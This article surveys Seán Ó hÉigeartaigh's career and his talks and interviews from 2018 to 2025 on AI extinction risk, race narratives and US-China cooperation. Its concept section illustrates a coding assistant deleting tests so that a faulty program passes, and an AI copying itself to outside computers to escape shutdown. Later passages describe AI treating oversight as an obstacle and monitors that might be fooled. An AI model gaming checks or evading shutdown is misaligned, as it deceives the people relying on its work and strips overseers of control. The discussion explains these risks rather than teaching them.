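# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's talks and interviews on AI risk and international cooperation

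## Who Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is and where he has spoken

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (anglicised as Sean O'Hegarty) is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who works on the risks and governance of advanced artificial intelligence. He has a doctorate in genomics, and since 2011 he has helped build and run several Oxford and Cambridge centres that study the dangers of new technologies. In his talks and interviews, he has argued that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe and that racing to build it makes catastrophe more likely. He has also come to argue that little evidence supports the popular view that China is racing the United States to human-level AI, and that this view hinders cooperation between the two countries.

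He has spent much of his career setting up and managing research programmes, and it shows in how he speaks. He tends to survey what specialists have found, point listeners to their papers, and then say where his own estimate differs. When asked about machine consciousness on the London Futurists podcast, he called himself a coward on the topic and named colleagues who work on it. The exchange is in *Human extinction* (2025), a transcript from the podcast app Metacast.

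### Career and institutions

Ó hÉigeartaigh came to AI from biology. His doctorate at Trinity College Dublin was in genome evolution, according to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). By 2011 he was working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including whether a new technology could destroy it. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

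He managed research at FHI. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where he now works, his Oxford projects included the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which he managed from 2011 to 2014, and the FHI-Amlin Collaboration on Systemic Risk, which he set up. In that collaboration, academics and the reinsurance industry worked together on models of catastrophic risk.

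The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2012. It studies threats from present or future technology that could cause human extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh was its founding executive director, and CRASSH, a Cambridge centre for research in the humanities and social sciences, credits him with securing CSER's funding and recruiting its research team. According to CSaP, he led the setting-up of CSER from 2013 to 2015 and its major research projects from 2015 to 2020, then served as acting director from 2021 to 2023.

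His jobs at Oxford and Cambridge overlapped. According to CRASSH, he led research programmes at FHI until 2015, two years after he began building CSER. An old biography from the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment lists him as both executive director in Cambridge and academic manager in Oxford. It is badly out of date now, but probably correct for those two years.

While CSER was still new, he also helped create the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies the opportunities and problems of AI. It opened in 2016 as an offshoot of CSER, with Price as its head, and Cambridge shares it with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Cambridge's ai@cam calls Ó hÉigeartaigh a cofounder of CFI, while CFI itself credits him only with "co-developing" it.

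He now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme that CFI and CSER run jointly. According to its website, the programme aims to shape the long-term effects of AI. Its staff study how AI might affect society in lasting or extreme ways and what could be done about it, and they work with policymakers and companies to apply their findings.

Ó hÉigeartaigh directs AI:FAR and no longer runs CSER, though sources differ on his exact title. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) lists him as programme director for AI:FAR. His CSaP profile gives the same role and adds that he is now a research affiliate and former executive director of CSER. *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a page from Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, lists him only as "Associate Director, Programme Director, CFI", which leaves unclear whether he is associate director of the institute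 or of the centre. The heading of SCAI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025), a participant page for the Singapore Conference on AI, gives his title as director of CSER. This appears to be a mistake, because the biography below it has him directing AI:FAR and matches the CSaP profile almost word for word.

Outside the university, he has advised the OECD, the United Nations, the Global Partnership on AI and the British government, including ministers. He also runs projects with research leaders in China and co-chairs the governance programme of the World AI Conference. This work is directly relevant to his third argument, in which he doubts that China is racing for human-level AI, because he deals with Chinese researchers regularly and has a professional stake in cooperation going well.

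### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A chess program does not qualify, but a single system that could do the work of a translator, a paralegal and a research chemist would be much closer. CSER (2019) called AGI the classic goal of AI research, but researchers have never agreed on exactly what counts as AGI, and some think the idea is nonsense. Ó hÉigeartaigh has mentioned the view that there will be no single point of arrival, just a spectrum of more and more capable systems, which would leave a race to AGI without a clear finishing line.

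An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pathogen that killed everyone would be a clear example. A volcanic eruption that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. The definition also covers outcomes where people survive, perhaps even in comfort, but never again have a say in what happens to the world.

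Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend it to have. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a faulty program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests. The assistant has followed the wording of the request, but the program is as faulty as before. In office software, this is an annoyance that somebody notices and fixes.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto outside computers before its operators manage to shut it down. Alignment and control are separate safeguards, and either could work while the other failed. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, even having both would not be enough, because the people in charge of an obedient and very powerful system might use it badly.

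Researchers also write about gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more of the economy and government to AI until they have no influence left, without a takeover or any single moment of failure. On the London Futurists podcast, Ó hÉigeartaigh used farmland to illustrate where this could end. He suggested that a system with no use for people would have little reason to keep so much of the planet for growing their food.

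His recent work relies mostly on the last distinction. An AGI race is an actual competition between companies or states to build AGI first. If two companies cut their safety testing short to beat each other to a more powerful model, they are racing, whatever they call it in public. A race narrative is the story that such a race is under way and must be won. A politician who tells voters that America has to reach AGI before China is spreading a race narrative, whether or not China is trying to build AGI.

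People can believe that the US and China are racing when they aren't, and that belief can start a race if each country speeds up because it thinks the other already has. In the Metacast transcript, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes several companies racing each other towards a dangerous threshold, each under a chief executive who thinks it better to get there first than to leave it to somebody less careful. But he speaks of a "perceived arms race" between the two countries, perceived mainly from the American side. Evidence that American laboratories compete hard with each other therefore doesn't show that China is racing too.

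### Talks and interviews

His confirmed appearances run from a magazine interview in 2018 to a conference in Singapore in 2025. The table lists the main ones up to April 2025, with the written record of each.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | Interview with David Hulme, publisher of the magazine *Vision* | General readers | Questions and answers, in two parts |
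| January 2019 | Talk, "AGI – Racing and cooperating", at the Beneficial AGI conference in Puerto Rico | AI researchers and specialists in AI governance | Slides (the organisers also posted a video) |
| 2023 | *In Reality* podcast with the journalist Eric Schurenberg, at the Dublin Tech Summit | Podcast listeners | Programme note |
| 23 April 2025 | London Futurists podcast, 43 minutes | Listeners with an interest in future technology | Machine-made transcript |
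| 26 April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI | Conference participants | Participant page, with none of his remarks |

The 2018 interview, *Vision*'s *Artificial Intelligence*, is the easiest to use because it gives the questions and answers in order and marks the speakers. CSER also announced the interview on its own site, which confirms that he is the one speaking. Printed interviews are usually edited, so small hesitations may be missing, but the steps of his reasoning remain. When Hulme quoted Bostrom on the existential risk of machine intelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the systems of the day from the ones Bostrom had in mind before he discussed the risk, a step that a list of his conclusions would have left out. Eight years later, *Vision* recommended the interview again as well worth rereading.

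The setting of the 2019 talk is clearer than its content. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019), the conference programme, lists him for twenty minutes in a session on strategy and governance. He spoke just after a debate among four speakers on the best way for AGI to emerge, and before a panel on opportunities for cooperation. The conference was part of a series that began in Puerto Rico in 2015, and that year it aimed to look beyond present-day AI to AGI. Its audience probably needed little persuading that AGI was worth discussing, though readers of a general magazine might have.

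Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides, *AGI* (2019), contain headings, short lists and a few quotations. They are good evidence of which subjects he raised, but poor evidence of what he concluded about them. One list, headed "'Races' in contemporary AI", covers national strategies, the hunt for research talent, business applications and emerging markets, and ends with the line "Competition can drive innovation". He may have meant that line as a sincere concession, or as a common belief he was about to qualify. The quotation marks around "Races" are weak evidence that he already had doubts about the word.

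The Dublin conversation is less well documented. New Thinking's *What does generative AI mean* (2023) is a programme note that lists topics, including what AI-generated text and images mean for public information, how to react to AI developers' misgivings, and the lessons of social media. It doesn't record Ó hÉigeartaigh's answers, which can't be reliably inferred from the questions. The note is undated, but 2023 is a fairly safe inference because its photograph is in a folder from July 2023 and it calls him acting director of CSER, a post he held until that year.

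The 2025 podcast is the fullest record of his reasoning in conversation. Its two hosts question him and sometimes disagree, so he has to explain why he holds a view and how firmly. When they press him for numbers, he gives them, but states his doubts and warns that he may not stand by them in a year.

The text still needs care, because software produced it and Metacast warns of inaccuracies. The evaluation group METR appears as "Meter", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky appears in one place as "Jukowski", and the reasoning test ARC-AGI appears as "RKGI". Anyone who knows the field will spot these easily, but other errors change the meaning. At one point he seems to tell a host that he "can't roll out" a scenario of sudden mass unemployment, where he must have said "rule out". The text also has no speaker labels, and an advertisement for another podcast sits in the middle. The flow of question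 and answer mostly makes clear who is speaking, but not always. After a comparison between future humans and present-day chimpanzees, somebody remarks that chimpanzees at least have the benefit of not knowing their position, and it could be him or a host. Long, reasoned answers can safely be attributed to him, but it is riskier to attribute stray one-line remarks.

He said on the podcast that he would be in Singapore the following week for an international meeting on AI safety, which fits the date on the SCAI page. Together these sources place him at the conference, but they don't show whether he gave a talk or what he argued there.

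The unevenness of the record matters most in judging whether he has changed his mind. He appears much more suspicious of the word "race" in the 2025 transcript than in the 2019 slides, but the difference may lie in the format, since a set of headings will always look more neutral than 43 minutes of talk. His published writing is a better guide because a paper has to set out its reasoning. On the podcast he said he was working on a paper about the race narrative and hoped to finish it within a couple of weeks.

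## Interviews on extinction and the dangers of AI

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave his fullest interview on the London Futurists podcast in April 2025. The hosts had invited him to discuss ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article published the month before that covers asteroids, plagues, nuclear war and even physics experiments. AI has only one paragraph of its own in the article, but it took up most of the interview, partly because the hosts kept returning to it and partly because he thinks it is one of the few things that might really kill everyone.

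### How he judges extinction risks

One host asked how anyone could get beyond guesses and Hollywood plots about human extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that people can, "with some difficulty", and began by explaining why humans are hard to wipe out. They live in almost every environment on Earth, and they can notice a threat, work out a response and pass on what they learn. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach nearly everybody, defeat every attempt to respond, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

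For this first step he recommended a 2018 paper by Avin and colleagues, which he called a great paper without mentioning that he is one of its authors. The paper sorts catastrophes by which critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh uses historical records where they exist. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, which allows a fairly firm estimate of the chance that one will hit Earth in the coming century, about 1 in 120,000. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses an even simpler record, the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping people out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in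 a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving would be about one in ten, so that figure is a likely but less certain upper limit. The longer history of the genus *Homo* lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

As Ó hÉigeartaigh and Higgins note, the risk researcher Seth Baum has objected that early humans didn't depend on power grids and global supply chains, so their survival may make our chances look better than they are. The method gives no estimate of the risk from AI, because people have never lived with superhuman machines as they have with volcanoes.

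That leaves expert judgement, which Ó hÉigeartaigh uses without much faith in it. He writes in the review that people who study human extinction "must fumble in the dark with what we have". The review cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Since wording alone moved the result by almost 14 points, many respondents probably had no settled number in mind.

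### Where he differs from Toby Ord

By comparison, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was about one in six. Unaligned AI accounted for most of that, at one in ten. Ord offered the numbers as rough orders of magnitude, any of which could easily be three times too high or too low.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Ord's figure for supervolcanoes is too high. Scientists once believed that the Toba eruption, 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped out humanity, but later evidence makes that unlikely. Eruptions that large may happen as often as once in 60,000 years or as rarely as once in six million, and volcanologists doubt that any single one could kill everybody. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the two men answering different questions. In a list of facts from Ord's book, 80,000 Hours' *Toby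 Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* puts the risk from supervolcanoes at a hundred times that from asteroids and comets combined, but this is the risk of a catastrophe that threatens civilisation, which is much easier to destroy than the species.

Climate change raises the same difficulty. Ord put its risk at about 1 in 1,000, according to MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), but he was counting permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's review covers only extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh also has a substantive reason for going lower, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide to 2.5–4 °C. He said on the podcast that this had probably removed both the best and the worst cases.

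The review also includes arguments against his view. In one model, clouds break up at very high carbon dioxide levels, adding another 8 °C of warming, and Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst climate outcomes "dangerously unexplored". Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a climate disaster could also matter indirectly, for example by leaving a smaller, poorer civilisation that might be unable to deflect an asteroid.

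He said he might put the risk from AI "a bit higher" than Ord did, mainly because Ord wrote before several years of rapid progress that had made big developments this century more likely. He also thought Ord's estimate of about 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers was too low. Most of the risk in Ord's list comes from things people have made since 1945, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found it hard to believe that the next eighty years would produce nothing comparable. When the two discussed it, their disagreement turned out to rest on governance. Ord expected humanity to get better at it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was less hopeful. He added that he might be too close to the subject to judge.

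### The bet and the one-in-three estimate

The hosts then asked for his timeline and his "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. He answered the timeline question by saying that about a year earlier he had bet another scholar, at roughly even odds, that AGI would not arrive by 2030. The bet suggests he put the chance of AGI by then below about one half, but gives little indication of how far below.

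His "outside view", based on other people's forecasts rather than his own reading of the technology, was 15 to 40 years (2040 to 2065, counting from 2025), with a long tail of later dates. But those forecasts were a year or two old, and company leaders had since made much bolder predictions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI that could do Nobel-level science by 2027 or even late 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave even odds that AI would be making breakthroughs on the scale of general relativity by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh was more conservative than either but reluctant to dismiss them.

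Ó hÉigeartaigh put the chance that it "all goes pear-shaped" if AGI arrives at about one in three. Ord's estimate is one in ten, but it covers the whole century and includes the possibility that nobody ever builds AGI, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh's assumes that somebody has. If he thought AGI was, for example, 80% likely this century, his overall estimate would be about 27%, nearly three times Ord's, so "a bit higher" was probably an understatement.

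The two estimates also cover different outcomes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord never made clear whether "unaligned AI" includes an obedient system controlled by a tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh's one-in-three estimate clearly includes misuse by people.

One of the hosts took the estimate to mean a one-in-three chance of extinction and wanted to talk about the other two thirds, in which he suggested people would share the planet with a superintelligence that liked them and could have a wonderful future. Ó hÉigeartaigh rejected this division because "pear-shaped" also covered poor futures in which people survive. He described people who no longer control anything, in a world whose science they can't understand. They might live as chimpanzees do now, mostly tolerated by humans, who decide how much land they may have.

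He also worried that if the odds are two to one in favour of paradise, somebody will ask why they shouldn't go first. The host quickly agreed that taking a 33% chance of extinction would be reckless. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that humanity gets one attempt at this and has no deadline. "We don't need to do it this century," he said. Even a much smaller chance of permanent disaster would be a reason to wait, provided that waiting makes the attempt safer.

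### Three routes to disaster

He credits the loss-of-control scenario to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's version, the AI has a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, and it treats human oversight as an obstacle to get around. It might then alter the Earth's environment on a huge scale to suit its purposes. People would die because its plans did not include their survival, even if it hated nobody.

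In the misuse route, by contrast, engineers have solved at least one version of the control problem and the AI does what its owners want. A government might build it into its weapons, or a small group might use it to dominate everyone else. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the perceived race between the United States and China made such uses more likely. The review adds that AI could speed up other dangerous sciences. When the hosts asked what else deserved attention, he chose biotechnology, where small groups can now do experiments that were far beyond them a few decades ago.

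The third route, gradual disempowerment, doesn't require an AI to rebel or a person to intend harm. Better alignment would help against the first route, and laws on military use would help against the second. It's harder to say what would stop the third, since each system might work as intended and each handover of control might be legal and save somebody money.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and one of the hosts disagreed about how AI would affect legal jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that if one paralegal with AI tools can do the work of ten, firms will employ fewer paralegals, because the world won't need ten times as much law. The host thought it might, because cheaper law would bring in new clients. In the host's view, people would keep moving up to harder work, and then nearly all the jobs would vanish within a couple of years or even weeks. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped for a gradual change because it would give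 society time to adapt. He didn't discuss the fact that people could fail to notice a gradual change until they had lost their influence, as in the third route he described.

The hosts also asked whether everyone should become a prepper and dig a bunker. Ó hÉigeartaigh favoured communities that can feed themselves when supply chains fail, but he thought no amount of preparation would protect anybody from an out-of-control AI. When people fail to prevent most disasters, they can still try to contain them or survive them. He thinks survival would not be an option in an AI disaster, and he would rather people spent their time on prevention.

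### Alignment, control and consciousness

Ó hÉigeartaigh was more hopeful about the engineering than his one-in-three estimate might suggest. Ten years earlier, many researchers feared that nobody could write down human values, with all their exceptions and contradictions, in a form a machine could use. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, have made that look easier. They give plausible answers to moral dilemmas, and in the Metacast transcript he says they can produce "facsimiles of human values". He also saw progress in tests that catch models behaving deceptively.

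The caution in the word "facsimiles" is warranted, because a model that can describe what a decent person would do won't necessarily do it. Ó hÉigeartaigh claimed only that a system that already has the concepts should be easier to align than one that has to acquire them from scratch.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AI governance had weakened. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, AI companies' voluntary promises had seemed likely to become binding rules. In April 2025 they were still voluntary, the Paris summit had sidelined safety, and companies were releasing some of their top models without the usual safety documents.

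Near the end, a host asked whether anyone could control a superintelligence, or whether people would inevitably become the chimpanzees. Ó hÉigeartaigh said he thought both alignment and control were possible. He said less intelligent things sometimes control more intelligent ones, at least in certain respects, but gave no examples. He also pointed to proposals by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for separate AI systems that would monitor the powerful ones. Such monitors would help only if they were reliable and hard to fool, and he didn't say how to ensure that. He added that developers would have to work very carefully, and he doubted they would if they thought an adversary was about to overtake them.

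One of the hosts, a former software engineer, was less confident. He put the chance of surprisingly bad behaviour at 50% or more, because new software often has unexpected bugs. Near the end of the transcript, a speaker who is almost certainly the same host warns that a system can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to try. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar point to Vision in 2018. He imagined a medical system that was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a human expert. He would still want to understand the 0.1% of errors, since the machine might fail in cases that a doctor would find easy. By that standard, good test results for a superintelligence shouldn't reassure him much.

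He tried to avoid the subject of machine consciousness, saying he doesn't know what consciousness is or how anyone would measure it, and that he prefers to ask what a system can do. The host pressed him, arguing that a conscious superintelligence would understand suffering and so might treat people better. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that humans are conscious and have often treated each other, and other species, badly.

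His own worry was about what people would be doing to the machines. If an AI has moral standing, it becomes hard to defend designing it to want whatever its makers want, or experimenting on its motives. Shutting it down when it misbehaves starts to sound, he said, "suspiciously close to murder". He would prefer not to face that problem on top of all the others, but he conceded that it would help to know whether an AI has moral standing.

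### What he said in 2018

Seven years before the podcast, Ó hÉigeartaigh worried mainly about people misusing existing AI. He told Vision that AGI was "very unlikely" to be less than a decade away and might take many decades. He said the AI of the time learned impressively from data, but researchers were "nowhere near" general intelligence.

Much of the interview concerned a report on the malicious use of AI that he had recently written with a large group of colleagues. They looked at digital, physical and political attacks. His clearest example was spear phishing, in which a criminal studies one valuable target and writes an email that the target will believe. It worked even on security experts, but it was rare because it took hours of skilled labour. Once software could do the research, write the message and imitate a familiar voice, many more people could try it. He also expected drone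 swarms that no human could fly by hand to become available as weapons within five to ten years. He was worried, too, about fake videos of politicians and propaganda that adapts to each reader's personality.

To reduce the risks, Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted machine-learning experts to work more closely with lawyers, policymakers, social scientists and the people who run infrastructure. He thought it a mistake to leave all the responsibility to scientists when funders, publishers and regulators could also act. He thought ordinary people should protect their online security and vote. He also talked about AI's benefits, such as safer cars and earlier cancer diagnosis, and described himself as "inherently an optimistic person".

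Hulme asked what would stop machines from taking over. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that humans would be able to overrule them for years and probably decades. Outside very simple games, no system could yet find creative ways to avoid being shut down, and he thought the average person didn't need to worry about it. He was more concerned about speed, citing the 2010 stock market crash, in which trading algorithms had helped to wipe out a lot of value before anyone could intervene.

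By 2025 he ranked loss of control first among the dangers of AI, and he no longer thought a shared effort between professions was enough without binding rules and cooperation between states. He had already said in 2018 that if people brought a greater intelligence into the world, it might be very difficult to turn back the clock, which is close to his later point about having a single attempt.

### The forecasts in December 2026

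The bet on 2030 has several years to run, and the 2018 forecast of "very unlikely" covers the years to 2028. But AI has kept improving quickly, and his side of the bet looks weaker than when he took it. It is now late 2026, the earlier of Amodei's dates. If AI can do Nobel-level science on that schedule, this will support the company leaders' timelines, which Ó hÉigeartaigh called very aggressive, and he will have been wise not to dismiss them entirely.

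The one-in-three estimate can't yet be tested because it depends on AGI arriving first. His hope of a wake-up call is easier to check. On the podcast, he suggested that large-scale fraud or a cyber attack might frighten the public and policymakers into taking safety seriously, since attitudes often change quickly after an event. One host was doubtful because he had expected self-driving cars to have that effect, but people in San Francisco had got used to them.

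In March, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had once heard constant warnings of extinction and had since moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. That description seemed right until the warnings came back later in the year, many of them from the companies that build the systems. In September, President Trump dismissed concerns that AI was too powerful, according to the Irish radio item *Are you worried about AI?* (Newstalk). In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) drew a different conclusion from the companies' warnings, arguing that the public pays for this technology and should demand more in return than promises of economic growth.

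Ó hÉigeartaigh had imagined that people would either stay complacent or become alarmed. He didn't consider that they might stop believing warnings they heard so often from interested parties. In early December a group of technology companies urged everyone to adopt new encryption quickly, and O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, treated it as that week's doomsday announcement. This wasn't the kind of event Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind, since readers hadn't lost money or had a power cut. But O'Connell's complaint would also apply after a real attack. She wrote that people who warn of catastrophe never seem able to name a project or company that could be shut down, or a person who could face sanctions. Ó hÉigeartaigh was more specific on the podcast, objecting to missing safety documents and to promises that stayed voluntary, but he didn't name the companies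 either.

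## Talks on racing and cooperation, from 2019 to the Asian forums of 2025

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave his Puerto Rico talk, "AGI – Racing and cooperating", on the afternoon of 6 January 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute's programme. One of the panels on cooperation that followed included Jason Si of the Chinese technology company Tencent. A paper Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote fourteen months earlier with Stephen Cave, a Cambridge colleague, explains some of the reasoning that his slides leave out.

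### Many competitions or one race

The slides open with Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world and a line from China's 2017 national AI plan about building a first-mover advantage. Both quotations treat AI as a contest for supremacy, but Ó hÉigeartaigh went on to describe many competitions, with different leaders that keep changing. One country may train the best researchers while another sells the most facial recognition cameras, and the country that comes second in either still has students or customers.

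An AGI race might work differently. In 2019 he called AGI a speculative prospect, but he expected it might at some point start to look imminent. People would then wonder whether there was room for many winners, and whether the leader could get so far ahead that nobody would ever catch up. He left both questions open and wrote "Beliefs matter" beneath them.

Researchers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning its holder could permanently dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that AGI would provide one so easily. A country whose AI was fifteen steps behind might be helpless, but a country one step behind might hold its own. It could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and they think AI companies can't yet keep out a determined state. AI that rapidly improves itself might still open up a large gap,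 but they argue that its owners would then be more likely to lose control of it, in which case the advantage wouldn't be theirs.

### The narrative, the race and the prize

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated the race narrative as a danger separate from an actual race. They thought the narrative had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But it can do harm before a race exists, because a minister who thinks the country is in a race will tend to see a safety law as a handicap and talks with the other side as a waste of time. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. The warning is still current. In June 2026, Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) published a collection of essays against treating AI as a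 zero-sum competition.

If a real race begins, developers have a reason to cut corners. Armstrong (2016) and his co-authors built a mathematical model in which each team chooses how much safety work to do. More teams, and more hostility between them, can raise the chance of disaster, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, presumably because a team that learns it is slightly behind will drop precautions to catch up.

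The last concern on Ó hÉigeartaigh's list is "What if race is won?" A race that ended without an accident or a war could still lead to the misuse he later described on the podcast, in which a small group uses an obedient AI to dominate everyone else.

His ideal was a global joint venture to build AGI safely, with people around the world convinced that they would share in the benefits. Otherwise, a country might expect to be cheated and so have a reason to start its own project. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of the company GoodAI recorded the same two worries, that safety would be neglected and that the benefits would not be shared, at a workshop that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh attended. In Puerto Rico he listed possible models for the venture as a topic for discussion, without presenting a design, and asked what would be "good enough" if the ideal was out of reach.

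### An invented example of why beliefs matter

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to be cautious or race. The numbers below are made up, and a higher number means a better result.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 10 each | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | 4 each |

Both sides do best if both are cautious, and neither gains by racing if the other is cautious. But being the only cautious one is the worst outcome, so A's choice depends on what A expects B to do. If B races with probability *p*, caution gives A an average payoff of 10(1 − *p*), while racing gives 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 8 − 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third, and above that A does better on average by racing.

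If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B will race, caution is worth 8 to A and racing 7.2. If a politician then gives an alarming speech about B and A's estimate rises to 50%, caution is worth 5 and racing 6, so A races, though B has done nothing new. B sees this and races too, and each ends up with 4 instead of 10. A will probably feel that the speech was right.

A's belief about the prize also matters. If A thinks a lone winner would get 12, because the lead would be permanent, racing is better whatever B does, and reassurance about B's intentions would no longer help. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say supporters of racing see the world this way.

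They start from that version and lower two payoffs. They lower the payoff for both sides racing because a race could end in catastrophe, and then the payoff for racing alone because a decisive advantage may never come. In the resulting table, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but better by racing if its rival races. With those payoffs, even a small chance that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. Their case against racing therefore also depends on a country's ability to influence its rival, since by racing it may cause the very race it fears. They warn readers to trust only the order of their numbers, so the one-third threshold above, which depends on the exact values, is only illustrative.

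### Agreement without shared principles

Correcting false beliefs that can start a race might help to prevent one. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues looked for such beliefs in relations between East Asia and the West in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They drew on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. They call mistrust one of the biggest barriers to cooperation, and argue that misunderstanding causes more of it than people usually suppose.

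Their best example comes from the Chinese plan that Ó hÉigeartaigh had quoted in Puerto Rico. In the original text, they write, China was to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center", which made China the only leader instead of one among several. Eric Schmidt, former executive chairman of Google's parent company, took this wording to mean that China would dominate the AI industries.

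Chinese scholars at the workshop said that people in China, in turn, often treat the United States as if it were the whole West, and so miss how differently Europe handles privacy.

Some mistrust has better grounds, and better translation would not reduce it. The paper itself mentions the use of AI to track the Uighur minority in China, and its use in immigration control and criminal risk assessment in the United States.

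For real disagreements, Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues borrow an idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that people who differ over fundamental principles can still agree on a particular case. Two governments could agree to require human approval for every missile launch, one out of respect for human life and the other to keep its generals in charge. Critics had objected that norms reached in this way may be too "thin" to mean much. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues answer that a norm is sturdier when several traditions support it, each for its own reasons. They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement of this kind, but it is a weak example because no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

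*Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), a commentary published in the same journal and year as *Overcoming Barriers*, also tries to fit culture into AI governance. It keeps human rights as the framework and argues that this framework must take cultural values into account. That makes it harder for a government to use cultural difference as an excuse for violating those rights.

Their practical proposals were modest, and a university could do much of what they suggested without waiting for a summit. They wanted more translation of important papers and reports, since many Asian researchers read English but few Western ones read Mandarin or Japanese. They also proposed moving major conferences between continents, so that the same people don't always face long flights and visa problems. Finally, they wanted universities to set up joint programmes and exchanges for doctoral students and young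 researchers.

It is less clear how any of this would restrain a superpower. The paper cites the experts who helped the United States and Russia reach a shared understanding of nuclear arms control, the scientists behind the protection of the ozone layer, and Google's decision not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter. But it acknowledges that it doesn't analyse power politics in any depth.

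They also concede near the end that reaching a global consensus on shared values would be much more urgent if superintelligence became possible. This admission is more damaging, because the rest of the paper depends on not needing that consensus. Their method may therefore work best for ordinary AI products and worst for superintelligence, the technology Ó hÉigeartaigh fears most.

About two and a half years later, Gabbott called the paper "fairly remarkable" in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* and noted that hardly anyone outside academia had paid attention to it. The meetings continued anyway, and *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023) records a series that ran from 2019 to 2022 with support from Cambridge. It lists Ó hÉigeartaigh among the 2022 speakers, alongside people from Malaysia, South Africa, Brazil and Russia.

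### What he made of Paris

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had a more modest goal than a joint venture. His commentary *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, discusses the February 2025 meeting that followed the Bletchley and Seoul summits. He wrote that the French organisers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" any discussion of risk. Companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report was given a back room. US Vice-President JD Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement.

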